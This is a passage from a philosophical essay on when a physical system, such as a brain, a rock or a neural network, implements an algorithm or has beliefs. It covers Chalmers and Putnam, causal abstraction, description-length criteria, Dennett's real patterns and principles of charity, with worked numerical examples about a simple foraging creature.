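Chalmers objects to Putnam that an implementation must also get right what *would* have happened in other circumstances. If the algorithm goes from A to B, a system in a state that maps to A must go on to a state that maps to B, however it got there, in all or at least most circumstances. Chalmers does not rely on the common objection that Putnam's states are unnatural jumbles, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would answer Putnam.

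Putnam's rock fails to implement the automaton for two reasons. First, even the transitions it actually made are not reliable, because a gust of wind that cooled it at 12:03 might have put it into a state that the map doesn't cover. Second, the map covers only one run of the automaton, and an automaton usually has rules for states that it doesn't enter on that run. If the alternating automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, nothing in Putnam's construction ensures that the rock has a state for C, let alone one that would lead to D.

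Chalmers then shows how a defender of Putnam could repair the argument. Suppose the system contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. The marks on a rock could serve as a dial. With the dial in position 1, the clock's successive states stand for A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial in position 2, they stand for C, D and whatever follows. Further positions cover any remaining states. Every state of the automaton, even one that never occurs, now corresponds to physical states that lead to the right next state. So any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

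Adding inputs and outputs rules out most of these systems. The creature's algorithm takes in evidence about food and sends the creature left or right, and a rock does neither. But a mechanical forager with no register could write down everything it has ever found, in order, and look up the complete list in an enormous table to decide where to go next. For each list, we can work out what the creature's register would have shown and map the list to the corresponding credence. The match holds for every possible list, so the forager implements the creature's algorithm, although it only remembers everything and behaves in the right way.

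Chalmers's remedy is to divide the automaton's state into several parts, making it what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Each part of the state has to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts have to depend on one another as the rules specify. The blog post *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes Chalmers as noting that finite automata of this kind have no more computational power than ordinary ones. They are harder to implement, though, because the mapping has to match the physical system to the automaton part by part.

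We need this constraint to tell apart the two men at the well, who behave alike but differ in their thirst and in their beliefs about the water. If credence and desire are separate parts of the algorithm, they need separate places in the brain, and changing one without the other should have the predicted effect. We can't run this test on the foraging creature, because its utility of 1 for food isn't stored anywhere, so an experimenter couldn't lower it. A causal match would therefore support the rule for choosing a site, but not the claim that the creature wants food.

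Critics still question why events that never happen should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the same series of states as any given automaton running its program. If a mind depends only on what actually happens inside a system, the weaker claim is enough for the critics' argument.

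The objection seems stronger for consciousness than for belief. Whether a man is in pain at noon plausibly depends on what is happening in him then. But whether he believes that the well is dry depends partly on what he would do if he were thirsty, so a theory of belief has good reason to include transitions that never happen. Lewis's interpreter already had information about what Karl would do in such hypothetical cases.

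### Matching interventions

Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a system depend on one another in the right way needs a precise statement, and the theory of causal abstraction supplies one. It treats both the physical system and the algorithm as causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for research on artificial neural networks, lists earlier uses on weather patterns and human brains as well. Geiger and colleagues use it to say when a system performs a computation. Their basic condition is

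$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *L* is the low-level system, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the system. The map *τ* translates the system's states into the algorithm's states, as Ku's implementation map does, and *ω* translates interventions in the same direction. If we intervene on the system, let it run and translate the outcome, we must get the same result as if we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

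Requiring the match to hold under interventions adds little for a system with only one variable, because setting the creature's register to −2 has the same effect as starting it at −2, and Ku's condition already covers every starting state. The requirement adds a good deal when the system has several parts. For example, if a surgeon changed only the part of a brain that carries thirst, the algorithm with only that desire changed would have to predict what the person did next.

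In the simplest case, which Geiger and colleagues call constructive abstraction, the interpreter sorts the low-level variables into groups and assigns each group to one variable of the algorithm. The creature's four switches form such a group. But many systems don't store information in such neat groups, so the interpreter may first have to redescribe the system with new variables. Geiger and colleagues call this redescription a translation, and it has to be reversible so that no information is lost. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the interpreter can translate the system and then group the resulting variables to get the algorithm.

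The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In earlier work, researchers trained a neural network on this task and looked for the algorithm inside it. They could not find groups of neurons that carried the intermediate results. But they did find the algorithm when they rotated the space of possible activity in a layer, which amounts to measuring the activity along new axes.

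Other translations are more questionable. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks whether the first pair match and separately works out the final answer from all four objects in a single step. No part of the circuit registers whether the second pair match. However, the second pair match exactly when the circuit's two results agree, so a translation can create a variable for it. Under that translation, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm of checking each pair and comparing the results. An experimenter could change the created variables one at a time only by changing the rule that produces the final answer. Geiger and colleagues accept that this counts as implementation, but they understand why someone might not want to explain the circuit's success that way.

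### When any algorithm fits

Putnam's problem returns in a stronger form if the translation can be chosen freely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five conditions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any neural network that performs the task. The result covers interventions that set parts of the network to values that some input could produce.

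The conditions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. No layer of the network may lose any information about the input, and every layer must have, for each possible output, some pattern of activity that can produce it. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues tried to find such matches in practice. To score a match, they ran a network on one input and replaced the activity that supposedly carried a variable with the corresponding activity from a different input. They then checked whether the network's output matched the algorithm's output after the same swap. They compared three kinds of map. The strictest could only pick out whole neurons. Linear maps could also rotate or reflect the space of activity. Non-linear maps could bend that space almost freely, because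 each was a reversible neural network trained to make the match succeed.

On the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps matched the obvious algorithm nearly perfectly in every layer, but they also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random connections. Linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, so a researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the intermediate results were no longer there in usable form.

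The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the other person. Sutter and colleagues could match it perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried, and less accurately to the smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, yet a sufficiently complex map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. An untrained model has no method for working out who received the mango, so the map must have supplied it.

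The one exception came on the task with two pairs, where Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the answer from there. All three kinds of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the network did seem to contain the information. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The successful maps did work on test examples that weren't used in training, so they had done more than memorise answers.

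The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but can find almost any algorithm in the network if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The more information a brain keeps about its past, the more free maps threaten Ku's procedure. Putnam's rock never repeats a state, the mechanical forager keeps a list of everything it finds, and the networks in the theorem lose nothing about their input. With a free map, we can use that stored detail to match them to any algorithm we like. The creature's register keeps almost no such detail, so it can match only algorithms that use one state or five, whichever map we choose. A brain presumably falls somewhere in between. A model of its firing rates would leave out most traces of its past,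 whereas a model of its molecules might keep many. Ku asks for a low-level model, which gives us the most stored detail to use in a free map.

### Which maps to allow

Requiring variables to correspond to whole neurons is too strict, since it would have missed the algorithm that a rotation revealed in the trained network. There is a better case for requiring linear maps, which neuroscientists often use to relate brain activity to models, on the reasonable assumption that other brain areas can easily read information stored in this form. But Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, and neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps allow too much or too little. The creature's credence and its log odds describe the same belief, though only the log odds are a linear function of *n*. A linear rule should therefore restrict how we locate a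 variable in the brain, but not the scale on which we express its value.

Some philosophers would first settle what a system's states are about, then reject any map that conflicts with the answer. This could exclude the rock, whose states have nothing to do with feeding sites. Ku can't easily use this solution, because Ku's procedure finds the algorithm first and then works out what its states are about.

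Geiger and colleagues prefer to separate implementation from explanation. They count any translation as implementation, since even a contorted one shows how someone could in principle control the system. A good explanation should also predict how the system will behave in new situations. If a child who has compared shapes and faces uses the obvious algorithm, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. A translation contrived to fit the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

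This limit is the most defensible, but it fits awkwardly with Ku's starting point. Geiger and colleagues concede that for one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what we could require beyond a match under some translation. Ku's interpreter already has a complete causal model of one brain, so no behaviour is left to predict.

The interpreter could still hide part of the model and check whether a map fitted to the rest predicts it. The creature's map passes this test. From the register values 0 and 1 we can learn that each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the odds by 4, and that rule gives the correct credences for the other three values. The rock's map fails because we can't infer the next minute's label from the labels for 12:00 to 12:06. Extending the map would require a new entry for every minute, so its description would grow as long as the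 history it describes.

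## Preferring the algorithm that compresses the brain's behaviour

A preference for short descriptions would rule out the rock's map, because that map is as long as the history it covers. Ku applied this preference to the brain's behaviour in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, applies it more precisely to the brain's "causal transition function".

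### Counting the bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of eight options takes three bits, and picking one of five takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32. Listing the foraging creature's transition function means writing down the next register value for each of the ten combinations of state and evidence, which takes about 23 bits. Five more bits record which site the creature visits from each register value, so the full listing takes about 28 bits.

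An attribution can replace the listing, at a cost of

$$L=L(A)+L(f)+L(T\mid A,f)$$

Here *L*(*A*) is the number of bits needed to write down the algorithm, and *L*(*f*) is the number for the implementation map. The last term is the number of bits needed to correct whatever the two together get wrong, or leave out, about the brain's transition function *T*. Statisticians call the policy of choosing the smallest total the minimum description length principle. Ku's outline doesn't divide the total this way, but we need all three terms. If we didn't count the bits for the algorithm, it could be the full listing, and if we didn't count those for the map, we could attribute the creature's beliefs to the rock. If we didn't count the corrections, we would choose the shortest algorithm whatever the brain did.

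*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes that a physical system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the pattern appears.

We can compare descriptions of the creature by writing them as Python programs and counting eight bits per character, ignoring spaces. In these programs, `a` is true if the creature goes left, and `e` is 1 for evidence that the left site is rich and −1 for evidence against. The Bayesian program also uses the odds `o` and the credence `p`. Both programs get two rows of the creature's table wrong because they ignore the register's limits. Correcting both rows takes about 11 bits in total, since we have to specify which of the ten rows each one is and give its right value.

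| Description | Program | Bits with 5 levels | Bits with 1,001 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full listing | none | 28 | 20,955 |
| Register rule | `a=n>=0; n+=e` | 99 | 130 |
| Bayesian rule | `p=o/(1+o); a=.2+.6*p>=.8-.6*p; o*=4**e`, with the map `o=4**n` | 347 | 378 |

For the five-level creature, the listing is much shorter than either program, since its 28 bits would hold only three and a half characters of program text. But if the register ran from −500 to 500, the listing would need 2,002 next values at about 10 bits each and 1,001 choices of site. The two programs would hardly grow, because only their corrections would get longer. The register rule becomes shorter than the listing at 13 levels, and the Bayesian rule becomes shorter than the listing at 33.

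The Bayesian rule never compresses the creature's behaviour better than the register rule does. Going left has at least as much expected utility as going right exactly when the credence is at least 0.5, which is equivalent to the odds being at least 1, and so to *n* being at least 0. We could shorten the program at each step, and the final version would contain no credence and no utility for food. Compression alone therefore favours "add one, subtract one, check the sign", which attributes no beliefs to the creature.

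The same arithmetic helps decide whether the creature follows Bayes' theorem with two mistakes or a version of it with limited odds. Writing the limits into the Bayesian program for the five-level creature takes 22 more characters, or 176 bits, whereas correcting the two rows takes only 11 bits. Description length therefore favours plain Bayes with mistakes, although Ku's matching condition, read strictly, excludes it. The register is stuck on about 60% of visits, but we count the correction only once because we are compressing the table, not a record of the creature's life.

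### The shortest possible description

A cleverer programmer might shorten any of these programs. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, removes this dependence on skill by taking the shortest program there is. For a string of symbols *x* and a programming language *U*, it is

$$K_U(x)=\min\{\,|y| : U(y)=x\,\}$$

where |*y*| is the length of the program *y* in bits, and *U*(*y*) = *x* means that *y* prints *x* when it runs.

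Most strings can't be compressed, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. So if a brain's transition function compresses well, we learn something substantial about the brain.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could add a few lines to it that go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The whole program might be only 100,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

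We can still find upper limits, since the string's complexity is no greater than the length of any program that prints it. But a ranking based on upper limits is provisional, because an attribution that looks complex may have a short program that nobody has found yet. Ku's proposed finite approximation would face the same problem.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the language, although only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*,

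$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

where *c* is the length of an interpreter, a program in *U* that runs programs written in *V*. Since *c* is the same for every *x*, the choice of language hardly affects the rate at which a very long string compresses.

This is less reassuring when we compare two attributions to the same brain. The Bayesian rule takes 248 more bits than the register rule, both with five levels and with 1,001. An interpreter can easily be longer than that, so the Bayesian rule could be the shorter one in a language with a one-character command for "update by Bayes' theorem and maximise expected utility". A brain's description might run to trillions of bits, but if two attributions differ by only a few hundred, the choice of language can still determine which is shorter.

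### Compressing the mechanism or the behaviour

Ku compresses the transition function, so an attribution has to account for how the brain's states change as well as what the body does. The two men who walk past the well have the same policy, so its shortest description is the same for both. But their transition functions differ if one man is very thirsty and has doubts about the water, while the other has neither the thirst nor the doubts.

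*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér, 2015) discusses a more extreme case, a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine could in principle pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, but the table would need more space than the observable universe, even for conversations of modest length. Gauvrit and colleagues conclude that minds must compress information, but that compression isn't enough for a mind, since image files are compressed too.

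If the table machine gave the same replies as some person, its outward behaviour would compress exactly as well as the person's, so we need the transition function to tell them apart. Changing one entry in the table would change the machine's answer to only one question, whereas changing one of a person's beliefs would normally change many answers.

Compressing the mechanism has a drawback. Suppose the creature's register consists of four switches. There are 16 arrangements of the switches and two kinds of evidence, so a table of which arrangement comes next has 32 entries of 4 bits, or 128 bits in total. Even if we can use an attribution to predict the next value of *n* in every case, we still need about 49 bits to specify which switches are on, unless they follow some regular order. We can't get those bits from anything about the creature's beliefs.

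In a model of a brain's molecules, this kind of leftover detail would presumably dwarf everything psychological. It adds about the same length to any two attributions that merge the same states, so it need not affect the ranking between them. But it does favour physical descriptions. The laws of physics are short, and together with an inventory of the brain's parts they generate the whole transition function with nothing left over, so a physical description would probably rank first if any description were allowed.

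Ku prevents this by considering only decision algorithms. For the creature, that excludes the register rule but allows the reading on which *n* measures how much the creature likes the left site. If going left has utility *n* and going right has utility 0, the program for maximising utility is the register rule itself. So favouring compression would still rule out the reading with credences, unless Ku's other requirements, including the aim of explaining as much of the brain as possible, outweighed the bits saved. A general proof shows that simplicity cannot single out a person's preferences either.

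### When a credence shortens the description

An algorithm with beliefs compresses behaviour better when one belief affects many different choices. Suppose an experimenter varies how much food the two sites offer, and the creature always maximises the expected amount. At *n* = 0 it goes left unless the right site offers more. At *n* = 1 it goes left until the right site offers more than 2.125 times as much, and at *n* = 2 until it offers more than 3.25 times as much, so checking the sign of *n* no longer predicts its choice.

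With 1,001 levels, we could list a separate threshold for each, but it is much shorter to calculate a credence from *n* and multiply it by the amounts on offer. A short description of this creature therefore contains a number that does the work of a credence. A determined opponent of beliefs can still rewrite the calculation. The threshold is

$$\frac{1+4^{\,n+1}}{4+4^{\,n}}$$

and this formula doesn't mention probability or food. But it gives the same answers as the credence does, for the same reasons, and a functionalist would say that a state with this role is a credence whatever we call it. What compression contributes is evidence that something in the creature plays the role.

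### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used compression to explain in what sense beliefs exist. He printed six frames of 900 black or white dots each. A program had made every frame by drawing five black bars on a white background and then flipping some dots at random. A sender can transmit a frame dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or describe the bars and list the flipped dots.

With 1% of the dots flipped, there are about nine exceptions. Locating each one takes about 10 bits, so together they take about 90. With 25% flipped, listing 225 exceptions this way would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the frame dot by dot. Even the best possible code needs about 730 bits for them, which leaves about 170 to describe the bars. With half the dots flipped, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

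Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Other creatures might see patterns in the frames that we miss, and those patterns would be just as real.

Several patterns can be real in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but does far more work for each bet. Both get rich. Brown may claim his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that he makes just as much money with less effort. Dennett thought there may be nothing to settle which of them is right.

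Dennett applied this to interpreting people. Jones and Brown might have different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants, and Brown might predict that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown's correct prediction doesn't prove that his account is better overall, because Jones may have been right just as often on other occasions when they disagreed. Dennett concluded that two conflicting accounts could be equally real, and that the observer would be free to choose between them.

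*Brainchildren*, The Bactra Review's review of a later collection of Dennett's essays, notes that Dennett considers only a single signal. Reproducing one particular frame of random dots takes a long description, but a very short program can produce frames of the same kind by tossing a coin for each dot. Ku's input is closer to this second case. A causal model gives the rules by which a brain changes, including the probabilities if the brain is noisy, so an attribution doesn't have to encode each random event in the brain's history. An attribution that mistakes a regularity for noise, as Jones does, still needs extra bits to account for that regularity.

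### Agents and devices

Compression can also help decide whether a system is worth describing as an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule for how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually does what best achieves it.

For some systems, we can guess whether it is simpler to describe them by a goal or as a device. We might say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but that doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. For the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves, a description as a device is an enormous list of numbers, but its goal is just to win at Go.

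To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues give each kind of description an initial probability of one half. They then apply Bayes' theorem to the system's outputs *y*, given its inputs *x*:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the agents under consideration, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same for devices. In the most general version of the theory, the average for devices is

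$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d 2^{-\ell_d}\,d(y\mid x)$$

where *ℓ<sub>d</sub>* is the length of the device's description in bits and *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives to the outputs. Each extra bit of description halves a device's weight. A good device therefore needs a short description that makes few mistakes, which is the same trade-off as in minimum description length.

Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which allowed about 10¹⁴ different devices even without random errors. An agent had one of four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the costs of describing the triangle's moves were:

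| The triangle's path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 |
| At random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

A difference of 10 bits corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1, so most of these results are decisive. Because the route was hard to find by reacting to walls, the triangle still counted as an agent when it took almost twice as many steps as it needed to reach the blue balloon.

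The triangle can move in four directions, so listing its moves takes 2 bits per step. Listing the random path takes only 200 bits, so by that standard the path contains no pattern of either kind. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two possibilities.

The results also depend on which kinds of agent are considered. The triangle that changed balloons counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. If each agent had to keep one goal, the agent description grew to 133 bits, and the device description was shorter. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method clearly classified it as a device. It might have seemed more like an agent if the available goals had included avoiding walls.

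Agents also had the advantage of knowing the whole grid and being able to plan the best route without lengthening their descriptions. We could account for this by requiring every description to include its own planning program. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device would then add at most the length of a general program for turning goals into actions. However long we watched, the evidence for "agent" could never exceed that fixed amount.

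Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising devices for computing time. If agents' planning still carried no penalty, almost everything might look like an agent, so they suggest counting the length of each goal twice. This correction may be sensible, but nothing in the theory sets the factor at two. They describe the resulting probability as subjective and expect it to reflect the observer's background knowledge.

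### A predictor that needs no beliefs

The commenter who asked Ku "better explanation for whom?" had in mind Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate the future from the laws of physics. The demon could predict which of two buttons a person will press and the detailed physical state of the person's brain, which psychology does not describe.

Dennett's essay describes a small world in which everyone is in the demon's position. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and a single rule determines its next state from the states of its eight neighbours. An arrangement of perhaps 10 trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess against itself. Anyone could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every cell. But someone who recognised the chess program could predict the next move by looking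 for a good one, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

This saves a great deal of computation, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the description. The starting arrangement and Conway's rule already determine every later state of every cell, so adding a description of the chess game would only make the full account longer. Describing the chess game helps only if we limit computing time or don't care about most of the cells. Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, and Ku's procedure assumes an unlimited amount of it. So the commenter is right that attributing beliefs wouldn't help the demon make predictions.

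It doesn't follow that beliefs aren't there. Ku had already given the functionalist answer that physical states with the right roles are beliefs and desires. The demon can predict every car on a motorway without the idea of a traffic jam, but the jam still exists, and the demon could find it if we told it what a jam is.

Compression gives less help than Ku needs, because someone still has to decide what makes a description the best one. Once we choose a language, whether a brain has a short description doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But the choice of the best description also depends on which details we are willing to ignore, how we weigh length against mistakes, and whether we count computing time. For the foraging creature, compression picks the description without beliefs unless we change the language or add another requirement.

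The commenter wants the demon to use people's own standards. If algorithms are compared by their length in bits, this would mean choosing a language in which a person's own concepts of belief and desire have short descriptions. That could settle many close comparisons without depending on the demon's interests. But the demon would already need to interpret the person to learn what those concepts are.

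## Preferring coherent and rational attributions (charity)

Compression favoured an interpretation in which the foraging creature has no beliefs about food, only a liking for the left site that rises and falls with its register. We would need another reason to say that the creature is learning where the food is. Ku's remaining requirements might provide one, since they concern how much sense an attribution makes of a system as an agent.

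Ku calls this part of the procedure "maximizing charity" in the abstract of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* doesn't use the word, and lists coherence, instrumental rationality and ambition as separate items. A short summary Ku gave a commenter leaves ambition out. Neither post makes ambition part of charity, and it is clearer to keep them apart because charity concerns how rational the agent is, while ambition concerns how much of the brain the attribution explains.

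### What the requirements would measure

An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Ku's posted outline gives no measure of incoherence, but decision theorists often use the amount that a bookmaker could win from the agent for certain. Suppose we read a register at 1 as a credence of 0.8 that the left site is rich and 0.4 that the right one is. The creature would then pay 0.80 and 0.40 for two bets, each of which returns 1 if it wins. Exactly one bet will win, so the creature pays 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 whichever site is rich. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, there is no sure loss.

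Ku also wants credences to cohere with the causal models that the brain represents, which excludes some readings that the laws of probability allow. On one such reading, the creature hates food and its credences are swapped, so a register at 1 means a credence of only 0.2 that the left site is rich. It still goes left when the register is at 1, now because it expects less food there, and its credences still add up to 1. But the reading is incoherent, because finding food on the left lowers the creature's credence that left is the rich site, even though it takes the rich site to have food more often.

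Instrumental rationality is about whether an agent's choices serve its ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether someone has reason to hold an attitude from whether it coheres with her other attitudes. Ku's requirement concerns only coherence, so a woman who wants above all to know how many bricks are in her street, and counts them efficiently, satisfies it perfectly.

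We could measure a failure of rationality by the expected utility the agent gives up. The foraging creature gives up none. A similar creature that went left when its register was at −1 would give up 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 each time. At the higher level, the foraging creature has no standards for revising its values, so it cannot violate any. An interpreter could therefore make anyone look rational at this level by attributing no such standards to them.

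Ambition counts against that trick, because an attribution without standards leaves some of a person's changes of mind unexplained. One way to measure ambition is by the share of the transition function that the algorithm accounts for. A candidate that covered only the creature's choice of site would account for 5 of the 28 bits in the full listing. If we were too ambitious, we would explain a man's sneeze by his desire to sneeze. Charity doesn't rule out this explanation, since a man who wants to sneeze and does so is perfectly rational. The main reason not to attribute the desire is that it makes the description longer.

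Requiring coherence and rationality doesn't decide between two readings of the creature. On the first, it has no credences and only likes the left site to varying degrees, and an empty site on the right makes it like the left more. On the second, it has credences and a single desire that never changes, and it treats the same events as evidence. The first reading meets the requirements too, because a creature with no credences can't have incoherent ones and this one always goes where it most likes to go. Both readings also cover all ten transitions, though most people would call the second more charitable.

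The reading with credences gains an advantage only if we also count a change of taste without a reason as a defect. Ku treats changes in value from "mere associations" as distortions, but only at a later stage, when working out what a brain would value if it decided better. The interpreter would have to apply the same idea when choosing the algorithm, and give it enough weight to justify the 248 extra bits.

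### Making people right and making them reasonable

The philosopher N. L. Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, in a discussion of proper names. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas 2023) retells his example. A man called Charles makes five statements about "Caesar", including that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and was married to Boudica. Nobody fits all five, but Julius Caesar fits four. Wilson's rule was to take "Caesar" to refer to whoever makes the largest number of Charles's statements true.

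W. V. Quine, whose work on translation influenced both Davidson and Lewis, used charity as a check on translations. If a whole tribe constantly contradicts itself according to a translation manual, the translator has probably made a mistake. Davidson extended the principle to everything a speaker says and believes. He thought an interpreter should interpret people as being right as often as possible, because an error needs a background of true beliefs to be about anything. If someone says there is milk in the fridge but doesn't believe that fridges are cold or that milk should be kept cold, we have little reason to think she is talking about milk or fridges.

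Davidson applied charity so strongly that he doubted anyone had ever believed the earth was flat. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against people who believed it. But Davidson allowed for "intelligible error", and came to speak of optimising agreement instead of maximising it. He later admitted in an interview that "charity" was a misnomer.

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, under which we should attribute to others the beliefs and desires that we would have in their position. In his example, Paul is at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight.

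If we only count truths, as Wilson did, Paul is talking about the man in the garden, since that makes his sentence true. Grandy thought this was plainly wrong. In Paul's place we would have no beliefs about anyone in the garden, but we might easily take the man in front of us for a philosopher, so we should attribute that mistake to Paul. Davidson could agree, either because the error is intelligible or because taking Paul to mean the man in the garden would make his other remarks false, such as "He's standing by the piano." Lewis would ask what Paul's evidence supports. If the man in the room is talking at length about Kant, Paul's belief about him is false but reasonable, whereas a belief about the man in the garden would be a lucky guess.

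Ku's requirements do not settle which man Paul means, because Paul's credences can be coherent and his choices can serve his ends whichever man it is. Any answer has to come from the later stage, where Ku determines what mental states are about. Lewis's version of charity requires more than coherence, even of desires. As Siantonas puts it, Karl can basically desire coffee but not a mug of mud. Ku's requirements do not rule out a basic desire for a mug of mud.

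Siantonas concludes from this history that charity should mean interpreting people as believing well, which is not always the same as believing truly. Philosophers still disagree about what believing well means. Robert Williams would choose the interpretation on which people are most rational, while Timothy Williamson would choose the one on which they know the most. Siantonas prefers the one on which a person's habits of thought are best suited to gaining knowledge.

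### When people reason badly

All of these principles assume that people are at least roughly reasonable. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active philosophy student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the students they asked chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

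A charitable interpreter might say that the students took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first option, and 57% still chose the option that Linda is both a bank teller and a feminist. We can always reinterpret the answers again, but at some point it is simpler to say that people judged by how well the description fitted Linda and got the probabilities wrong.

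*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes that people depart from rationality systematically. Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but a systematic bias does not. An interpreter who assumes that people are rational will therefore keep mistaking the bias for a belief or a preference, however much behaviour the interpreter observes.

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that people can reason badly and still clearly have beliefs. In one of his examples, a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and hands back 11 cents. The boy surely believes that he was given a quarter and that the lemonade costs 12 cents, but an ideally rational agent with those beliefs wouldn't think 11 cents was the right change. Stich thought we attribute beliefs to people because they resemble us, including in their mistakes, which is close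 to Grandy's view. Dennett replied that there may be no fact about exactly what the boy believed when he made the mistake. That seems plausible for a momentary mistake, but it doesn't help with someone who makes the same mistake all day.

Another reply treats charity as a default that evidence can outweigh. Suppose we start with odds of 20 to 1 that a woman's credences are coherent, and she then gives three answers that are each four times as likely if her credences are incoherent. The odds are now 64 to 20, or about 3 to 1, that they are incoherent. This fits Quine's view that charity is a matter of which errors are likely. It fits Ku's account less well, because Ku's interpreter already has the complete causal model and can receive no further evidence. Only the other requirements can then outweigh charity, and whether they do depends on weights that Ku's outline leaves open.

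A more ambitious defence is that many apparent errors are sensible given the limits of the mind that makes them. Herbert Simon called the general idea bounded rationality. Its more recent form, resource rationality, means judging an agent against the best that anything with the same time and memory could do.

The foraging creature shows how much difference this can make. If the two sites are equally likely to be the rich one, the creature goes to the wrong site on about 3.8% of visits in the long run, because a short streak of bad luck can carry its register across zero. A more stubborn creature has the same five register values, but ignores a random 99% of contrary evidence when its register is at either limit. It goes to the wrong site on only about 0.4% of visits.

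A register at its limit can't record how much evidence has accumulated. Stubbornness compensates for this, though it makes the creature look badly biased by the standard of Bayes' theorem. It is a disadvantage early in life, since a creature that reaches the wrong limit stays there for about 125 visits on average. Whether stubbornness is rational therefore depends on the creature's life expectancy as well as its memory.

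### Phobias and addictions

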